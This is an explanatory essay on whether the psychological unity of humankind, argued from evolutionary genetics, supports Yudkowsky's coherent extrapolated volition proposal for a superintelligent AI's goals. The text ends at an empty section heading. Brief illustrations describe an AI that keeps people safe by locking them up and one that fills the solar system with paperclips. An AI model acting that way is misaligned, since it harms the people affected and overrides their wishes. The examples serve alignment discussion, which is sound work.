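# The psychological unity of humankind as a premise of coherent extrapolated volition

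## The shared human mind and the proposal to extrapolate human wishes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. The AI's programmers would have it work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought better and had matured further together, and then act where those wishes agree, rather than give it a fixed list of goals.

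The psychological unity of humankind is an older claim from anthropology and evolutionary psychology. It holds that all human groups, and nearly all individuals, have the same set of complex mental mechanisms, such as those for seeing, learning a language, and feeling fear or jealousy. Evolutionary psychologists call this set the species-typical cognitive architecture; a shorter name is the shared design.

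The psychological unity of humankind matters to coherent extrapolated volition because a search for agreement among billions of people is more likely to succeed if their minds all share one design. But if that design is a biological fact about present-day humans, people who learn to alter human biology could end it.

### The unity claim

In the nineteenth century, Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), the founder of German anthropology, formulated the claim as the "psychic unity of mankind", the doctrine that all human beings have a similar mental makeup and that the similarities between their cultures have similar causes. According to Lancaster University's *Psychic unity of mankind* (2019), Franz Boas adopted the doctrine in the United States and Edward Burnett Tylor in Britain, and anthropologists today generally accept it but no longer build theories on it.

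The modern version comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Since the 1960s, molecular geneticists had found very large amounts of genetic variation within species, including humans, which Bastian had not known about. This variation led some behavior geneticists to doubt whether a description of common human nature was worth much. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) set out to show that genetic uniqueness and a universal human nature are compatible.

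Tooby and Cosmides began with a distinction modeled on genotype and phenotype in genetics. A person's innate psychology consists of the mental mechanisms and developmental programs that the genes specify. Manifest psychology consists of the traits, habits, and behavior that an observer sees. The same innate mechanism can produce very different manifest results when it receives different inputs. Similarly, diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but no diet will turn her into another kind of animal. Tooby and Cosmides use "human nature" to mean the universal set of innate mechanisms, so two people can live and behave quite differently and still have the same nature.

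Some differences between minds come from genes rather than experience. Tooby and Cosmides made the stronger claim that these are generally quantitative variations in the parts of mechanisms that everyone has. They reasoned that a complex adaptation, an evolved mechanism that needs many genes working together, would rarely be inherited intact if its genes varied substantially from person to person, because genes are reshuffled in each generation.

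In the *Introduction* to the collection *The Adapted Mind*, Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992) made the same view the central premise of a new field. They wrote that human nature is universal mainly at the level of evolved mechanisms, and much less so at the level of cultural behavior. A custom that exists in one society but not another therefore shows how shared mechanisms respond to local conditions, and is not evidence against the claim.

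This protects the claim from much ethnographic evidence, perhaps too well, so its supporters need another test. Cosmides and colleagues proposed one. If natural selection could build complex new mental mechanisms within a few thousand years, peoples with a long history of farming would differ sharply in mental architecture from peoples who hunted and gathered until recently. The researchers reported no such difference, but at that point they cited only earlier work by Barkow, one of the three co-authors.

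### Machinery, settings and values

People who say that humans are "all alike" may mean that everyone has the same mental machinery, that the machinery has the same settings in each person, or that everyone holds the same values. These are separate claims, but people debating CEV often fail to distinguish them.

Anger illustrates the difference between machinery, settings and values. The machinery is the working mechanism that lets a person get angry at all, and the settings are how easily anger starts and how strongly it runs. Whether the person thinks an insult calls for revenge or forgiveness, and would still think so after long reflection, depends on values. Two brothers can have the same machinery but different tempers, and the short-tempered one may be the one who believes in forgiveness.

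Cosmides and colleagues compared the mind to WordStar, a text editor of the period that had the same functional design on every computer it ran on, so the same keystrokes always deleted a line. Their comparison can be extended to differences between people, since two copies of the editor can have different margins and contain documents that contradict each other. Psychological unity means that people share a mental design whose settings can vary within limits. It does not imply that they agree about what matters.

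Yudkowsky made similar distinctions three years before he proposed CEV. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a plan for an AI that would benefit humans and not harm them, described each person as the sum of three layers. The "panhuman" layer contains the complex adaptations that all humans without neurological disorders share; he guessed that each occurs in at least 99 percent of the population. The "Gaussian" layer contains quantities, such as levels of ability or the intrinsic strength of an emotion, that almost always fall along a bell curve. The "personality" layer contains beliefs, memes and other learned material.

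The panhuman layer is the mental machinery that all people share, and the Gaussian layer is the variation in how that machinery is set, which includes personality. Values fit the Gaussian layer less neatly than personality does, because they also depend on shared machinery and on learning. A person's concern for strangers, for example, depends on having a capacity for sympathy, how strong it is, and what the person has learned about who deserves it.

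Yudkowsky wanted the AI's morality to rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers, and not at all on the personality of the programmer who built it. He proposed to derive a single standard by superimposing people's preferences. In this scheme, a person's preference is a cloud in a space of possible events, denser where an event satisfies the preference more strongly. He expected that combining all of humanity's clouds for a preference in the panhuman layer would produce a slightly larger cloud that still had a clear center. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, because each person's selfishness centers on a different person, while altruistic preferences would add up. He compared this to the difference between incoherent light and a laser.

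The argument is weakest where it infers a clear center from shared psychological machinery. People with identical capacities for altruism would still have widely scattered extrapolated wishes if they had learned to direct that altruism at different people, such as kin in one place and fellow believers in another. Yudkowsky gave no evidence in that passage of how closely people's extrapolated wishes overlap. He doubted that anything in the personality layer would affect the final outcome, and said a majority vote could settle the matter if something did.

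### What Yudkowsky proposed in 2004

CEV dropped the separation into layers and started from whole people, including their learned beliefs. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced it with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but would not help him. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. An extrapolated volition is what a person would want after a specified process of learning, reflection and growth.

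In the example of the boxes, the process is so short that nobody notices it. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what code a safe AI should run. He would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. The program he wrote would depend on the course his education took. Some of his present wishes would still apply. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips.

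Yudkowsky defined humanity's coherent extrapolated volition in what he called poetic terms, mainly through four conditions on the wishes that the AI should consult.

- *If we knew more.* This is Fred and the diamond: correct the mistaken belief and see what the person then wants.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and after another week of thought would see and prefer a simpler way. Yudkowsky stretched the phrase to cover thinking better as well as more quickly.
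- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
- *If we had grown up farther together.* People form their views in company. The extrapolation therefore has to estimate how they would influence one another, and should not model each of them as if alone in a padded cell.

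Under the rest of the definition, the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes converge and support one another. People's own wishes determine which of their desires the extrapolation should take into account, so someone who would rather not have a grudge count can have it left out.

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available forecast is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you did not. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the wish to the person's present self, and it ranges from wishes the person would readily agree with to wishes they would find incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that distance should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't". Suppose our remote future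 selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can grasp. He thought this a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Yudkowsky thought people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only a short distance. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, because humans are bad at extrapolating one another and too ready to interfere in other people's lives in the belief that they are helping. Under CEV, a machine would extrapolate people's wishes further than he thought any politician should.

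Coherence means that many extrapolated volitions strongly agree and that no strong disagreement counters them. Unlike in a majority vote, the clarity and strength of preferences count. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference held by 60 percent. Blocking an action should also be easier than getting one approved.

Yudkowsky uses "dynamic" for the procedure that estimates people's volition from knowledge of their minds. The programmers supply the "initial dynamic," which only has to be good enough to work out what procedure humanity would prefer. It can then rewrite or replace itself. The replacement might be a better extrapolation, a constitution or no AI at all. If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop visibly and safely rather than guess.

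The text is a draft. Two days after writing it, Yudkowsky decided that his rules on coherence and influence might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt, so he made them optional. He left both the original rules and the correction in the text. The percentages above are only examples of the kind of weighing he had in mind, not a specification.

### Which humankind

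CEV needs a starting population, and in 2004 Yudkowsky chose "humanity's billions as they exist today". Their joint volition could later include others, such as chimpanzees. The unity of the human mind is a background assumption in his argument against giving an AI ten moral commandments, not part of the definition of CEV. He argues that such principles make sense only to a listener who already has human emotions, and that people overlook this because everyone they talk to has them.

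In June 2008 Yudkowsky wrote an essay for general readers on the psychological unity of humankind. He repeated the evolutionary psychologists' reasoning and concluded that all humans have very nearly the same mental design, apart from some differences between the sexes. The essay did not mention CEV, so readers have to infer the connection.

A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more explicit about whose wishes to extrapolate and more cautious about what those people have in common. It describes an AI that would do what "currently existing humans" would want if they had the AI's knowledge, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better, to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, if nearly everyone would object to a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they would not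 agree on pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the toppings. The entry calls it unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions, whereas in 2001 Yudkowsky had expected differences of upbringing to disappear.

The Arbital entry also describes CEV as far too difficult a goal for a first advanced AI. It suggests CEV as a possible goal for a second one, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger. Such a delay would give people more time to change before their wishes are extrapolated.

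In a 2001 footnote about the minds of AI programmers, Yudkowsky had already listed technological tampering with the brain and brain–computer interfaces as exceptions to the usual bell curve of ability. He wrote that genetic engineering would also matter if superhuman intelligence arrived late enough for the technology to mature and the enhanced children to grow up, but he put the probability of that at effectively zero.

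Some people might instead alter their own brains or their children's genes before anyone can build an AI fit to carry out CEV. "Currently existing humans" would then include these modified people, and there might no longer be one "humankind" to extrapolate.

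## Why sexual reproduction should give all humans the same complex machinery

Each child receives half of each parent's genes in a fresh mixture. Tooby and Cosmides gave this mixing, called recombination, as their reason for expecting complex mental machinery to be universal. Yudkowsky added a numerical example in a 2008 essay.

### How genes that need one another spread

Tooby and Cosmides compared an organism to a car engine, which will stop working if someone substantially changes the design of almost any one part. An engine can take a slightly better part without trouble, but a radically different one will work only if the parts around it change to match. Engineers can make all those changes together, but mutations arise at random, and a full matching set will practically never appear in one animal. Evolution therefore proceeds mostly by small changes to a design that already works.

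The order of the changes also matters. Suppose that gene A makes infants look at faces, and that a new version of gene B helps them use what they see to tell relatives from strangers. The new B is useless to an infant without A, so natural selection favors it only to the extent that A is common. Yudkowsky concluded that A has to become nearly universal before B gets much of an advantage. Once B is also common, a gene C that depends on both can spread, and then a gene D. The older genes become hard to replace, because a change that would improve A by itself may break B, C and D. Some of the genes that control the growth of a human embryo still have recognizable counterparts in fruit flies.

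Tooby and Cosmides used the two sexes to show what would happen if people carried genes for different complex machinery. Female reproduction depends on a uterus, fallopian tubes, a system for producing milk, and hormone receptors in the brain, and by their account these require the coordinated action of thousands of genes. If only women carried those genes and only men carried the genes for male organs, their children would inherit a random half of each set and could not reproduce as either sex. In reality, both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both designs, and a switch early in development determines which set becomes active. Tooby and Cosmides identified the switch as the gene for a protein called the H-Y antigen. Geneticists found the actual switch, a gene on the Y chromosome called SRY, later the same year, but the correction does not affect the argument.

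### The arithmetic of six genes

Yudkowsky gives the example of a mechanism that needs a particular version, or allele, of each of six genes. If each needed allele makes up 10 percent of the copies of its gene in the population, someone who drew one copy of each gene at random would have a one in a million (0.1⁶) chance of getting all six.

But people have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If the needed allele is dominant, meaning one copy is enough, the chance of having it is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 per gene. The chance of having all six is 0.19⁶, or about one in 21,000. If a person needs two copies of each allele, the chance drops to one in a trillion. These chances are much higher when the alleles are more common.

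| Frequency of each needed allele | One copy of each gene drawn | Two copies, one is enough | Two copies, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 90% | 53% | 94% | 28% |
| 99% | 94% | 99.9% | 89% |

At a frequency of one in 21,000, about 380,000 people in a population of eight billion would have the complete mechanism, but few of their children would have it too. A person with the mechanism usually has only one copy of each needed allele, and passes each one on with a probability of slightly more than a half. If the other parent is a random member of the population, the chance that a child has the whole set is about 3.6 percent, or one in 28. Selection therefore has little opportunity to favor the combination, however useful the mechanism is.

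Six genes is also very few, since Tooby and Cosmides thought that complex adaptations require hundreds or thousands. If a mechanism needed 1,000 dominant alleles, each at a frequency of 90 percent, only about one person in 23,000 would have the complete mechanism. At 99 percent, about 90 percent of people would have it. The more genes a mechanism needs, the closer each must be to universal for most people to have it.

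All these figures are based on the assumption that people inherit each gene independently of the others. But genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, and the most serious exception to the argument depends on this.

### Differences that the argument allows

Recombination is more likely to break up a mechanism when more of its genes vary, so it does no harm to a trait that depends on one gene. Tooby and Cosmides cited two such traits that selection has favored in some populations: the ability of adults to digest milk sugar, and the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria. A single faulty gene can also stop a mechanism from working, even if the mechanism takes a thousand genes to build, as happens in the metabolic disease phenylketonuria. Biologists call a gene disabled in this way a knockout. A few people may therefore lack machinery that everyone else has,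 but the argument implies that no one has complex extra machinery of their own.

Genes can also affect settings, such as how easily a person becomes angry. Tooby and Cosmides thought that whole populations might differ slightly in such settings, since the best threshold for anger is unlikely to be exactly the same everywhere. They expected this kind of selection to be slow and to need long isolation. Differences in settings can look like differences in machinery. For example, after the same frightening encounter with a snake, one person may develop a phobia and another may not, because the same mechanism needs stronger evidence of danger to respond in the second person.

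One design can also produce different people in different surroundings, just as diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that childhood conditions may adjust human minds in a similar way. Violent treatment early in life is a sign of a violent society, and a mechanism that responds by preparing the child for such a society might explain why abused children are more often aggressive as adults. They offered this as a hypothesis, and the aggression has other possible explanations, including genes that parents and children share.

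They added a complication they called reactive heritability. Suppose everyone has the same mechanism, which makes a person aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed. Strong people will then be aggressive more often than weak people. Because strength is partly heritable, aggressiveness will be too, even though people do not differ in the genes for the mechanism. We therefore cannot tell from a trait's heritability alone whether people differ in the mechanism itself or in something the mechanism responds to.

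*Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, a review of the field's disputes, reports that some evolutionary researchers, including Penke and Winegard, see a conflict between a universal human design and the moderate or high heritability of many psychological traits. Tooby and Cosmides reply that these critics confuse underlying mechanisms with observable traits, and that heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people. Almost everyone is born with two legs, so the heritability of leg number is practically zero, even though genes specify it. Strong selection on a trait over a long time usually leaves little heritable variation in it.

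The reply is sound but incomplete. If selection makes people alike, it is harder to explain why they still differ in so many genes. Tooby and Cosmides attributed much of this variation to parasites. A disease organism can pass through nearly a million generations in one human lifetime, and it adapts to the proteins of the body it lives in. It must adapt again to children whose proteins differ from their parents'. Tooby and Cosmides compared people to three houses with the same floor plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. The residents would notice little difference, but termites from the wooden house could not eat the others. On this theory, selection favors varied proteins within a uniform design. The varied proteins also slightly change how each brain works, which produces heritable differences in temperament and ability that have no function of their own.

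### Weak selection and balanced types

Yudkowsky's statement that gene A must be nearly universal before gene B can gain much is too strong. Suppose B gives people who have a working A a 5 percent advantage in surviving offspring and has no effect on anyone else. If only 20 percent of people have A, B's average advantage is 1 percent. Selection for B is then five times weaker than if everyone had A, but it still operates. By a standard approximation in population genetics, the chance that a new favorable mutation escapes accidental loss is about twice its advantage, so B's chance falls from roughly 10 percent to 2 percent. If B harms people who lack A, it can spread only if the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit, because four people lack A for every one who has it.

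This objection affects how a complex adaptation evolves more than it affects the outcome. As B spreads, A becomes more useful, and each gene's spread favors the other until both are nearly universal. Selection weakens quickly, however, when a gene depends on many others that are still rare. If a sixth gene works only in people who have five others, and each of those is present in an independent 20 percent of the population, only one person in 3,125 can benefit from it. An advantage of 5 percent then shrinks to an average of 0.0016 percent. Geneticists often put the long-term effective size of the ancestral human population at around 10,000. At that size, chance outweighs selection once an advantage falls below about 0.005 percent. Two or three interdependent genes can thus rise together from low frequencies, but selection could not assemble an elaborate mechanism while most of its parts were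 rare.

Frequency-dependent selection is a more serious difficulty because it can preserve differences indefinitely. Under this kind of selection, a variant does better the rarer it is. Tooby and Cosmides described brown and green moths hunted by birds that learn to look for the more common color. Moths of the rarer color escape more often and become more common until the birds switch, so neither color ever eliminates the other.

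The same can happen with behavior. Biologists use a simple model in which "hawks" fight over food and "doves" retreat from hawks and share with other doves. Suppose the food is worth 2 points and an injury subtracts 10. When two hawks meet, each has an equal chance of winning the food or getting hurt, so each averages −4. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average 1 each. Hawks therefore do better than doves when they are rare and worse when they are common. The two strategies do equally well, at 0.8 points per meeting, when hawks make up 20 percent of the population.

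The model gives the proportion of hawkish behavior but not how individuals produce it. Every animal might act as a hawk one time in five, or judge from its own size when to fight. Or a fifth of the animals might inherit a gene that makes them hawks for life. Only the last possibility divides the population into inherited types, and even then the gene could be a switch between two programs that every animal carries. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that such switches might exist in humans but expected them to be rare, because a gene fixes a person's strategy at conception, whereas a mechanism that responds to circumstances can adjust the strategy to suit them. A genetic switch is better mainly when the body has to start developing early in a direction it can't reverse, as it does in becoming male or female.

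Yudkowsky asked why both positions of a switch would persist long enough to evolve two complex programs, when the better one should replace the other. He allowed one exception, the sexes, since neither can drive the other to extinction. Frequency-dependent selection can also preserve both programs without sex differences, so he needed a second exception.

Tooby and Cosmides set three conditions for treating human personality types as balanced strategies: the traits must vary together as a set, the combination must make adaptive sense, and each type must do less well as it becomes more common. They considered introverts and extraverts as a possible case. Impulsive people might need prudent ones to rescue them, and prudent people might need impulsive ones to push them into worthwhile risks, but a researcher would have to show that this happens, that it leads to a stable balance, and that the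 predicted balance matches the actual proportions. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three conditions.

Researchers have since come to take such differences more seriously. *Evolutionary and differential psychology*, a 2013 review, lists frequency-dependent trade-offs among the plausible sources of some personality differences. *Specialised minds* (2022) describes a growing body of research on humans and other animals that finds individual differences to be adaptive. If that is right, Tooby and Cosmides were too quick to treat most heritable personality differences as noise. This weakens the case for shared machinery less, because selection can maintain a range of settings on one mechanism just as well as it can maintain two mechanisms.

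### Supergenes, the ruff and human inversions

Tooby and Cosmides also made the stronger claim that alternative strategies "cannot, in principle, be coded for by suites of genes that differ" from person to person. In a footnote, they recognized a possible way around this. If many genes that work together lay on one stretch of chromosome and recombination did not separate them, people could inherit the whole set as a unit, which biologists call a supergene. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that nobody had ever observed such linkage between even 20 genes that function together in humans, and that nobody should expect to.

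The ruff, a wading bird, shows that a supergene can maintain very different types within one sex. Most male ruffs are "independents", which have dark ornamental feathers and defend small territories where they display to females. "Satellites" are paler, hold no territory, and court females on the territories of independents. The rare "faeders" are small, look like females, and mate by stealth. Males inherit the differences in size, plumage, hormones and behavior between these types as a set.

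Two papers explained this in 2016, *A supergene determines highly divergent male reproductive morphs in the ruff*, by Küpper and colleagues, and *Structural genomic changes underlie alternative reproductive strategies in the ruff*, by Lamichhaney and colleagues. Both found that satellites and faeders carry an inversion, a piece of chromosome that broke off and rejoined backwards. It arose about 3.8 million years ago and is about 4.5 million base pairs long, and Küpper and colleagues counted about 125 genes in it. When a bird has one normal and one inverted copy, the two cannot exchange genes properly along that stretch, so the inverted genes are inherited together. The satellite form appeared about 500,000 years ago, after a rare exchange between the normal and inverted versions. The inversion also breaks an essential gene, so an embryo with two inverted copies dies. The inversion has still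 survived, presumably because its carriers do well when they are uncommon.

"In principle" was therefore a mistake. Evolution can produce inherited types that differ in a coordinated set of genes, provided something first stops recombination in that part of the genome. It is less clear how different the underlying machinery is. All male ruffs share the rest of the genome and most of their anatomy and behavior, and some of the 125 genes may not contribute to the differences. Loveland and colleagues (2025), in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, traced the low testosterone of satellites and faeders mainly to one gene in the inversion, whose enzyme converts testosterone into a less active hormone. Much of the difference between the types may therefore come from different testosterone levels acting on machinery that all male ruffs have.

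Humans also have large inversions, which geneticists had not mapped when Tooby and Cosmides wrote. *The origin, global distribution, and functional impact of the human 8p23 inversion polymorphism* (Salm et al., 2012) examines one on chromosome 8 that is about 4.5 million base pairs long, the same length as the ruff's. Its frequency varies between populations, and it is associated with differences in the activity of several genes. A smaller inversion on chromosome 17, about 900,000 base pairs long, occurs on roughly a fifth of European chromosomes but is rare in Africa and almost absent in East Asia. *A common inversion under selection in Europeans* (Stefansson et al., 2005) estimates that its two forms have been separate for up to three million years, and reports that Icelandic women who carried the inverted form had more children.

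The evidence so far suggests that these inversions have small effects, though in theory they could have become supergenes for different kinds of people. Okbay and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic variants associated with subjective well-being, depressive symptoms, and neuroticism*, linked inversions on both chromosomes to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low. But neuroticism varies continuously, and each inversion accounts for only a tiny part of the variation. No one has found a human inversion that divides people into types with different bodies and behavior, as the ruff's inversion does. The nearest human equivalent is the Y chromosome, which mostly does not recombine and determines sex.

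### Wilson, Buller and recent evolution

In *Adaptive genetic variation and human evolutionary psychology* (1994), the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson challenged the emphasis on universals. He argued that natural selection can maintain heritable differences in behavior, so psychologists should check whether those differences have functions before dismissing them as by-products. In 1998 he and two colleagues applied this approach to Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate other people, and interpreted individual differences in it as a mix of cooperative and exploitative strategies.

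Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed for much of this in 1990 by accepting balanced strategies, switch genes and selection on settings. The remaining disagreement is about how common such cases are, and theory alone cannot settle it. Wilson's point matters even if everyone has the same machinery, because recombination will not remove the conflict in a population where some people inherit a stronger inclination to exploit others.

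The philosopher David Buller attacked the idea of a universal human nature more broadly in *Adapting Minds* (2005). He argued, among other things, that selection can keep genetically different psychological types in one population. A review in the magazine *Skeptic* divides his case into two attacks, one on the "Swiss Army knife" model, in which the mind consists of very many specialized modules, and one on particular findings about step-parents and sexual jealousy. The reviewer answers the first by saying that evolutionary psychologists debate modularity and do not treat it as dogma.

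The genetic argument does not depend on that model. Recombination breaks up any mechanism that depends on many variable genes, whether the mind contains thousands of specialized mechanisms or a few general ones. If Buller is right about modules, the design is different but people still share it. His claim about inherited types does bear on unity. Switches or supergenes could produce such types, but neither is known to have produced complex minds of different designs in humans.

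Critics also point to recent evolution. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, noted that many human genes have undergone recent selective sweeps, in which a favored variant spreads quickly through a population. They concluded that evolutionary psychology should stop assuming that the mind is adapted only to the conditions of the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch that ended nearly 12,000 years ago. Sweeps show that human genes have kept changing, but each sweep takes time. In a population of 10,000, a variant with a large advantage of 5 percent needs about 400 generations, or some 10,000 years, to spread from one copy to everyone, which is roughly the whole period since farming began. Several variants can spread at the same time, so settings may have shifted in many ways, but a new mechanism whose parts had to evolve one after another would have taken much longer.

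The genetic argument therefore makes it very unlikely that any human group, or any scattered minority, has a complex mental mechanism that the rest of humanity lacks the genes to build. An exception would need special genetics, such as a genetic switch that selection keeps in balance or a large block of genes that do not recombine. Such a block would leave traces that geneticists can look for.

The argument cannot show how far the settings differ. For example, it predicts that nearly everyone has the genes for sympathy, but it sets no lower limit on how strongly a person feels it. Someone who almost never feels sympathy has the same mechanism as other people in the geneticist's sense, but may still act as if it were missing.

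## What the extrapolation proposal needs people to have in common

Coherent extrapolated volition needs people to agree in at least some of their wishes once they have learned and reflected. Everyone can have the genes for sympathy and still disagree about what should happen to the world. Yudkowsky never set out in one place how much of the necessary agreement he expected to come from humans' shared psychological design.

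### What Yudkowsky wrote and what readers inferred

The 2004 proposal does not use the phrase "psychological unity". Its closest phrase is "our shared emotional psychology", which appears in the argument against giving an AI ten commandments. Yudkowsky gave other reasons why people's extrapolated wishes might agree.

One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on psychological unity guessed that it prepared the way for an argument that humans have a more or less objective morality. The reader objected that people differ enormously by human standards, and that whatever they all share cannot settle a moral dispute, since nobody could hold a view that really went against human nature. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was not groundwork for that argument, but did not say what it was groundwork for. A later reader connected the essay to CEV, suggesting that if human minds are alike, human desires might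 overlap a lot. But the reader doubted this, because people who are all selfish want conflicting things.

The claim that CEV depends on psychological unity is therefore mostly an inference. The inference is reasonable but needs some care, because a shared psychological design would help some parts of the proposal much more than others.

### What a shared design would contribute

Yudkowsky's clearest example concerns the things people care about but would forget to list. It treats a person's concerns as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where x is a possible state of the world and each term measures how well x satisfies one drive. The number 245 stands for the "hundreds of drives" that Yudkowsky believed humans have. Programmers who give an AI ten commandments transfer at best rough copies of the first ten terms, and the AI would ignore the other 235. If U₁₁ is liberty, the AI might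 keep everyone safe by locking them up, much as the robots do in the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*. Yudkowsky added that human minds do not really run on such functions, so the formula only illustrates the problem.

CEV avoids the list by having the AI find the drives in people's minds. This step would work even if every person had a different set of 245. Shared drives matter when the AI combines the results. Suppose Ann and Ben both value liberty and comfort, each scored from 0 to 10. Ann gives liberty 80 percent of the weight and comfort 20 percent, and Ben does the reverse. A world with 9 points of liberty and 3 of comfort is worth 7.8 to Ann and 4.2 to Ben, and if the points are swapped, so are the values. Ann and Ben will never agree on which world is best, but a world with 1 point of each is worth 1 to both of them, and both would want to prevent it. People who share drives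 but weigh them differently can therefore agree on many disasters to avoid without agreeing on a goal. This suits the system Yudkowsky wanted, which would respond more readily to "don't" than to "do this".

A shared design also gives people a reason to accept an extrapolation that includes their enemies. Yudkowsky imagined unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers who want to build a superintelligence. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that he would also want them to take. They decide to tell him to extrapolate all of humanity, because they expect that people who knew more would see the truth of Islam. He expects a different result but can accept the same procedure. Each side has to believe that knowledge and reflection would correct the other's errors, which is easier to believe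 about a mind built like one's own.

The later Arbital entry gives a version of this argument that requires less faith in other people. Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated wishes to differ. Alice would like the AI to follow hers alone, but she needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, who have no reason to think that her wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. The obvious compromise is to extrapolate everyone's wishes. This doesn't require people to agree about values, as long as nobody can tell in advance which people have similar ones. If Alice, Carol and Dennis knew that they had one kind of mind and Bob had another, they would have an incentive to leave him out.

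### Reasons for agreement that do not come from biology

Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would not force people's wishes to cohere, and he listed reasons why they might cohere anyway. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, and these should disappear as people learn more. Some come from bad solutions to problems, which people would drop if they reasoned better. Others come from impulses that people would care less about if they became who they wished to be, or that they would not want the extrapolation to include.

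Yudkowsky also argued that love adds up while hatred cancels out. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and their opposing hatreds cancel. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This updates his 2001 argument about selfishness and altruism. But hatreds cancel only when the groups are of similar strength and hate each other. If 60 percent of humanity hates the same 1 percent, the hatred adds up too. He would then have to rely on the victims' strong objections, or on the haters being wrong about the facts or wishing they did not hate.

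The reasons about knowledge and thinking also depend on shared psychology more than they seem to, because learning removes disagreements that come from mistakes but leaves differences in values. Two people who disagree about euthanasia only because they expect different consequences will agree once they know the consequences, since they already care about the same ones. An AI that wants only paperclips could learn every fact that humans know and think flawlessly, and it would still want only paperclips.

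### If the wishes do not agree

The proposal does not assume that agreement always exists. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open and wait where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. He also accepted that the attempt might show that humanity can't be said to want anything. In that case the programmers should not force the system to produce an answer, because a forced answer would not describe what humanity wants.

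Yudkowsky allowed a short search for a better way to extrapolate what people want. The system could vary how far it extrapolated people and try two different orders for the steps. If neither order produced coherent wishes, it should give up. Someone he called a Last Judge might also review the result and decide whether to let the AI proceed. The search had to be short because a programmer who tried many definitions of "want" would eventually find one that gave the answer they hoped for.

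Agreement did not have to be complete or precisely measured. Yudkowsky described an AI that is 99 percent sure that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on some proposal. He thought that might be enough for "emergency first aid" to civilization, and even for writing the system's successor.

Yudkowsky thought that giving everyone their own wish, which would need no agreement, might be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point. Individual wishes would affect one another, and the programmers would have to write permanent rules for handling this, because separate individual procedures would have no way to revise them. A collective procedure could still decide later to give power to individuals.

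The AI can leave local disagreements alone, such as those over pizza toppings. If people's extrapolated wishes conflict on everything, including whether to let a machine kill everyone, then according to Arbital the programmers have probably defined "wish" badly. The entry compares the AI to someone fetching juice for two friends who like different kinds. That person can look for a kind they both like, flip a coin if there isn't one, and certainly avoid bringing poison.

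The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a deeper objection, which concerns the meaning of "right" as well as the behavior of an AI. In Yudkowsky's later moral philosophy, what is right is roughly what the speaker would want after learning all the facts and hearing all the arguments, to the extent that this extrapolation is coherent. Dai pointed out that a typical person's morality might not cohere at all, in which case "right" would refer to nothing, although it surely ought to mean something even then. A shared design would not prevent this, because the incoherence would be inside each person. If the design itself contains drives that cannot be reconciled, everyone may be incoherent in the same way.

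One reply in the discussion was that Yudkowsky's informal writing was too imprecise to support such a strong conclusion. Dai agreed that the approach might still work with better definitions of extrapolation and coherence. The Arbital entry suggests another reply, though it does not mention Dai. Some people prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but a friend could still help, for instance by asking which they would pick if offered all three, or by making sure none of the pizzas is poisoned. Similarly, "right" could have a definite meaning for some questions and none for others.

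That addresses partial incoherence, but total incoherence is harder to address because the advice to look for a better definition assumes that people can recognize a bad one. To do so, they would need some idea of what helps people, or of what is right, that does not come from the extrapolation. Dai made a similar point.

### If only a fifth of people care about kindness

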